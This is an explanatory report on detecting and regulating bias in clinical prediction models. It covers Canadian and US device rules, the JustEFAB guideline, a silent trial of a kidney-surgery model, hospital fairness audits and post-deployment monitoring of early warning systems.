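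Health Canada licenses medical devices, including software, but in 2022 its device rules did not specifically address algorithmic bias. Only makers of higher-risk devices had to submit evidence from studies, and companies initially chose the risk category themselves. Guidance also largely excluded software that was meant only to support a clinician's decision and did not process medical images or signals. A model that advised a nurse about a patient's risk could therefore fall outside licensing.

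The reasoning was apparently that a professional overseeing the software would keep patients safe. Da Silva and colleagues reply that drugs must pass rigorous testing even though physicians prescribe them, and that most clinicians could not detect a hidden fault in an AI tool by themselves. The evidence on automation complacency supports their argument.

They recommend that Health Canada assess the risk of bias before it licenses a product. Developers in every risk category should take all reasonable steps to train on data that represent the intended patients, and should describe the people in the data so that hospitals know the product's limits. After licensing, the regulator should monitor whether errors fall disproportionately on groups that the training data under-represented. They argue that human rights law is a weak substitute because it applies only after someone has suffered discrimination,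 and because a patient would struggle to connect an injury with a design decision made years earlier.

This goes further than the JAMIA article in one respect, because a national regulator could combine results from many hospitals, which would ease the problem of small groups. But it has its own gap, because representative training data would not have prevented the harm from the cost algorithm, which came from the choice of label.

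Regulators had also asked for representative data. In October 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator jointly issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, as the law firm RPC's *New guidance on Machine Learning* (2021) reported. One of them, listed in *AI principles proposed by select organizations*, is that datasets should represent the intended population. Such principles describe good practice but do not by themselves oblige a company to publish its model's sensitivity for each group.

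According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial makeup of their datasets. Hospitals that bought the other systems could not tell from the disclosures whether their own patients resembled the people in the data. In an action plan for AI software, discussed in *Considerations for addressing bias in artificial intelligence for health equity*, the FDA has since stated that bias matters. It has also set up "predetermined change control plans", in which a maker describes in advance how it will alter a model already on the market. These plans do not cover unaltered models, which can still become less accurate as patients and treatments change.

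Monitoring after approval is the part of regulation most like the JAMIA proposal, and in the United States it is mostly up to the manufacturer. *The illusion of safety*, a 2025 report addressed to the FDA, says that monitoring varies across the industry and that outsiders can see little of how companies do it or whether it works. It recommends standard methods and measures that include patients' outcomes. *Introducing a fairness checkpoint for data quality and evidence during regulatory review* proposes acting earlier, by having FDA staff consider fairness at a specific point in their review.

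Device regulation also leaves out many tools that affect care. In 2023 a panel convened by two US federal health agencies issued *Guiding principles to address the impact of algorithm bias*, which cover even simple rules derived from data, such as "if acute myocardial infarction, give aspirin". The panel was right to include these rules, since a rule that any doctor can read may still serve some patients worse than others.

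Other proposals divide responsibility among more parties than the safety tradition does. Duke-Margolis' *Preventing Bias and Inequities* (2022) gives duties to developers, purchasers, the FDA and whoever first records the data, including health systems, insurers and makers of wearable devices. These data originators should reduce bias in subjective descriptions of patients and note where their data may differ between populations, for instance because a sensor works less well on some people. A hospital is both a purchaser and a data originator, so it would have to examine its own records as well as the products it buys.

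National rules cannot replace the hospital's part in this work. The Regulatory Review describes an algorithm that learned to recognize features of the hospital where it was developed instead of patients' symptoms. Such a model could do very well in tests at that hospital, and the fault would appear only when someone tried it elsewhere.

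## How a hospital would check a model for bias

JustEFAB, the 2023 SickKids guideline with McCradden as first author and Goldenberg as last, sets out a procedure hospitals can use to check their own records and the models they buy for bias. The team first chooses which groups of patients to compare, then examines the data and labels. Once it has a model, it compares performance across the groups and decides which gaps matter ethically. Next comes a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients' data but the people giving care can't see its outputs. They can see the outputs in the clinical evaluation that follows. The hospital continues to monitor the model for as long as it uses it.

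### Choosing groups and examining labels

The team names the groups it will compare in advance because anyone who searches finished results for long enough will find a gap. If a model works equally well for everyone and the team makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A stricter standard for each comparison lowers that chance but makes real gaps easier to miss. McCradden, Goldenberg and their colleagues acknowledge that many comparisons weaken the statistics, which is a reason to keep the list of groups short.

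JustEFAB compares groups by one attribute at a time, which can hide gaps between smaller groups, another limitation it acknowledges. Suppose a model detects illness in 50% of ill Black women and ill White men, and in 90% of ill Black men and ill White women, with equal numbers in each group. Its sensitivity is then 70% for women, for men, for Black patients and for White patients, so comparisons by sex alone or race alone show no difference. In practice, the review *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* cites higher rates of missed diagnosis for Black women in medical imaging, which such comparisons can conceal. Combining attributes would reveal these gaps, but it would also require more comparisons, with fewer patients in each.

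Two of the guideline's cases show why the team has to examine labels before it trusts any of these numbers. One concerns reports of drug use, which exist only when someone suspected a patient and wrote it down. If staff suspect members of one group more readily, two patients who behave identically will have different records, and a model trained on the reports will partly predict whom staff suspect.

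In the other case, clinicians miss postpartum depression. If the model also fails to flag an ill mother, a test against her records counts that as a correct answer. A hospital could instead screen a sample of mothers from every group, whatever their records contain, and test the model against the results. This is harder to do for drug use, because testing everyone for drugs would itself be a burden. The hospital may do better to drop the drug use label and predict something else.

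The authors concede that labels are crude. Even a careful team may have only a yes-or-no record of whether a patient was diagnosed with depression, and may find the patient's race recorded only as "Other".

### Deciding which gaps matter

JustEFAB gives a team three values to weigh when it finds a gap. Predictive accuracy is how well the model's predictions match what happens to patients. Formal justice means treating people alike when they are alike in the relevant respects. Distributive justice is the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, which can mean giving more to people who start with less.

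The guideline's asthma case separates predicting which children will develop asthma from allocating asthma care. For prediction, accuracy comes first, because evening out the predictions between neighborhoods would hide real risk, as in the damp housing example. For allocation, suppose a clinic has 50 places in a home visit program, and two children have the same predicted risk. One child's parents can drive her to a specialist, but the other's cannot. Distributive justice gives the clinic a reason to offer the place to the second child, and a more accurate prediction would not provide that reason.

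The drug-use reports violate formal justice because patients who behave alike receive different scores. If the hospital wants to know about drug use, the reports are also inaccurate, but testing the model against the same reports would not reveal this inaccuracy.

The guideline therefore also allows algorithmic fairness methods, despite the doubts in the 2020 critique. A fairness adjustment is acceptable when the gap is ethically significant, so that leaving it uncorrected would mean treating patients by identity instead of clinical need. If the model misses depression in one group of mothers because earlier clinicians missed it, adjusting the model brings care closer to need. Evening out the asthma predictions would move care further from need.

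The weak point is the judgment about need. A team that wants to launch its model can always suggest a clinical explanation for a gap, and the people judging the gap may have built the model. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a systematic review, recommends that the hospital set a minimum level of performance for each group in advance and not use the model for any group where it falls below that minimum. This stricter rule leaves less room to explain gaps away. But it doesn't cover how to allocate places in an asthma program, and it works poorly for groups too small to show whether the model has met the minimum. A hospital could reasonably use both approaches, with the minimum as a backstop.

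### The silent trial

McCradden and Goldenberg had already included the silent trial in their 2022 research ethics framework, as the second of three stages. It follows exploratory development on stored data and precedes a prospective clinical evaluation. This order limits the risk to patients because researchers learn how the model behaves on current patients before its predictions can affect anyone's treatment.

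*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how a SickKids team that included Goldenberg and McCradden put this into practice with a model for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Many of these infants recover without treatment, but some need surgery. Doctors usually follow the infants with ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and some infants also have tests that involve radiation and a catheter. The model was meant to predict from an ultrasound image which kidneys would need surgery, so that fewer infants would go through those tests.

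The developers had trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 patients. From August to December 2020, one team treated new patients as usual while a separate research team ran the model on the patients' scans and recorded its predictions. The table shows how the model performed as it was repaired. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

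| Model | Tested on | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-back part of the stored data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of kidney added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Image files also converted | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained on both datasets | Second silent trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

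In the first silent trial, the model flagged all 523 kidneys. If doctors had relied on it, every infant would have looked like a candidate for surgery. The model would still have passed a fairness test called equalized odds, which requires sensitivity and false positive rates to be equal across groups, because flagging everyone makes both rates 100% in every group.

The team first suspected that differences between the patients were the cause. The new infants were younger, averaging 35 weeks old compared with 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, the AUROC rose to 0.85. Nobody could have found this problem by studying the stored data, because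 all those images had the same format.

Kwong and colleagues then checked the retrained model for bias by sex, side of the swelling, make of ultrasound machine and postal code. Sensitivity was at least 95% in every group that had any obstructed kidneys. Their results show a specificity of 48% for swelling on the left side and 60% on the right, although they write that it was above 50% in all cases. Infants with left-sided swelling would therefore be more likely to have tests they don't need. This gap isn't related to social identity, so it probably isn't ethically significant in JustEFAB's sense, but a patient safety team would still want to fix it.

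The result for girls is less certain than the article suggests, because it is based on only six scans of obstructed kidneys. The model identified all six, and the article gives a 95% confidence interval of 100% to 100%. An exact calculation gives about 54% to 100%, and even that assumes the scans are independent, although the same child could contribute several.

The team did not compare patients by race or family income. Postal code came closest to a social measure, but they grouped patients by its first letter, and in Ontario the letter M covers all of Toronto, including its richest and poorest neighborhoods. They also chose to label a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that whether a child has surgery depends on families' preferences and surgeons' judgment.

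They also surveyed families. Of the 44 who answered, 34 said that knowing whether their child would need surgery mattered most, and 68% supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that AI would replace their conversations with the doctor.

### What an audit takes

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives a rare account of how much work such a check takes. It describes audits at Stanford's hospital system of two models that predict death within about a year. Hospitals use the models to choose which patients to talk to about the care they want near the end of life. One model came from Epic, a large supplier of electronic records, and the other from Stanford.

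The researchers asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year, or two years in primary care, because waiting a year to see who died would have taken too long. They treated "no" as a positive label. Clinicians who were asked by message got a bag of chocolates, and in primary care 70 of 79 replied.

Using clinicians' answers as the label was practical but crude. In earlier studies, clinicians answering this question identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who later died. In primary care, clinicians picked out 68 patients, while the Epic model's risk scores added up to only about 16 expected deaths. Part of that difference could arise because the clinicians were considering two years and the model predicts one. If doctors misjudge how ill some group of patients is, their answers will carry the same mistake into the audit.

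The Stanford model was already in use, so the clinicians could also see its flags. One of the two oncologists who supplied labels occasionally looked at them when a patient had a rare cancer. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this favored the Stanford model. A silent trial prevents this problem only if the hospital runs it before putting the model into use.

The most troubling result concerned Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was listed as "Other". On the cancer wards, the Epic model flagged 28 of the 105 hospital stays with a positive label, or 27%. It flagged only 2 of the 22 such stays for this group, and none of the 13 for men in the group. Thirteen stays is a small sample (an exact 95% interval for the men's sensitivity reaches about 25%), but the Stanford model also had lower sensitivity for men in this group. The result deserves a closer look, and a hospital might reasonably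 hold off using the Epic model on those wards until someone has investigated it.

The audit provided almost no information about many other groups. The data for the Epic model on the cancer wards included only two stays by Black women. Lu and colleagues rightly treat differences based on fewer than ten patients as inconclusive, but this means the audit was least informative about some of the patients it was meant to protect.

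The audit took 115 person-hours over eight to ten months. That is about three weeks of full-time work for one person, so labor alone cannot explain why it took most of a year. Participants most often named poor demographic data and lack of access to data as barriers. A hospital could remove much of the access problem by giving auditors access before they start. Poor demographic data is harder to fix because it depends on what patients were asked at registration and what the clerk typed. Lu and colleagues recommend that whoever is responsible for a model require an audit before deployment.

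The ten clinicians who saw the results took them seriously. All ten said that subgroup performance would affect their decision to use a model.

A small sample can also make a model look fairer than it is. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns of critical deterioration in a pediatric intensive care unit and reports that it "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups". The model caught 83% of events in White patients and 57% in Black patients, with a 95% interval for Black patients of 33% to 81%. The 26-point difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), so it could be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the model works equally well for both groups. Under JustEFAB, a team would have to ask what happens to the children whose deterioration the model misses, and it would be sensible to collect more data before calling the model fair.

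### Once staff can see the outputs

A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to a model, so JustEFAB adds a clinical evaluation. One of the more complete examples is the evaluation of CHARTwatch, an early warning system on the general medicine wards of a large academic hospital. *From compute to care* explains that the software runs every hour, collects each patient's laboratory results and vital signs, and sends alerts about high-risk patients to the phones of doctors and the nurse in charge.

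*Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* summarizes an evaluation by Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025). They examined predictions, care and outcomes by age, sex, homelessness and two measures of the patient's neighborhood, comparing patients before deployment with patients treated between late 2020 and mid-2022. Sensitivity was broadly similar across the groups, but specificity was lower for the oldest patients, who would therefore get more false alarms.

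A check of the model alone would have missed the largest change, which was in care. Among patients experiencing homelessness, the share with new code status orders, which record whether a patient should be resuscitated, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. There was no significant change among other patients. The summary treats the rise as an improvement, because the hospital's response plan called for conversations about patients' goals, and these had rarely taken place with homeless patients. That is plausible, but a count of orders doesn't show what the orders were or whether they matched what the patients wanted. If many of them limited treatment, someone should read the charts before counting the rise as a gain in equity.

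Deaths outside palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but no single group showed a significant change after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons. They compared two periods without randomizing, so something other than CHARTwatch may have caused the overall fall. They also had no reliable data on race, gender identity or language, and too few deaths and transfers to analyze combinations of attributes. Without data on how clinicians responded to alerts, they could not have detected whether doctors responded more slowly for some patients.

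Many hospitals start with less information than this. Hundreds of hospitals have adopted Epic's Deterioration Index since 2017. According to *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd, 2023), Epic does not report the index's performance by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Byrd tested the index at eight hospitals in the American Midwest and found that measures of bias were 14% worse for American Indian or Alaska Native patients and 19% worse for patients who chose not to disclose their ethnicity. Any audit that dropped patients with missing data would exclude the second group.

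Some hospital systems check models for bias themselves. Mackin, Major and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net* that New York City's public hospitals assessed two models in their records system. Published research, though, rarely addresses equity. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* reviewed 121 studies and found that 105 did not mention it. Only eight reported performance by group or tried to reduce bias. The emergency medicine review found one study that reported subgroup performance in the way the review recommends, and none that had set a minimum beforehand.

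Monitoring is the least developed stage, and JustEFAB acknowledges that prospective monitoring remains a gap. The emergency medicine review proposes recalculating subgroup performance at fixed intervals, tracking how often staff override the model for each group, and making one named person accountable for the audit. The recalculated figures will need careful reading, because a useful model changes the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose that in each of two groups, 100 patients would deteriorate without help, and the model flags 80 of them. Prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 40 of the flagged patients in group A but only 10 in group B. In group A, 60 patients still deteriorate, 40 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 67%. In group B, 90 deteriorate, 70 of them flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 78%. A hospital that looked only at sensitivity would conclude that the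 model was failing group A, even though group B benefits less from it.
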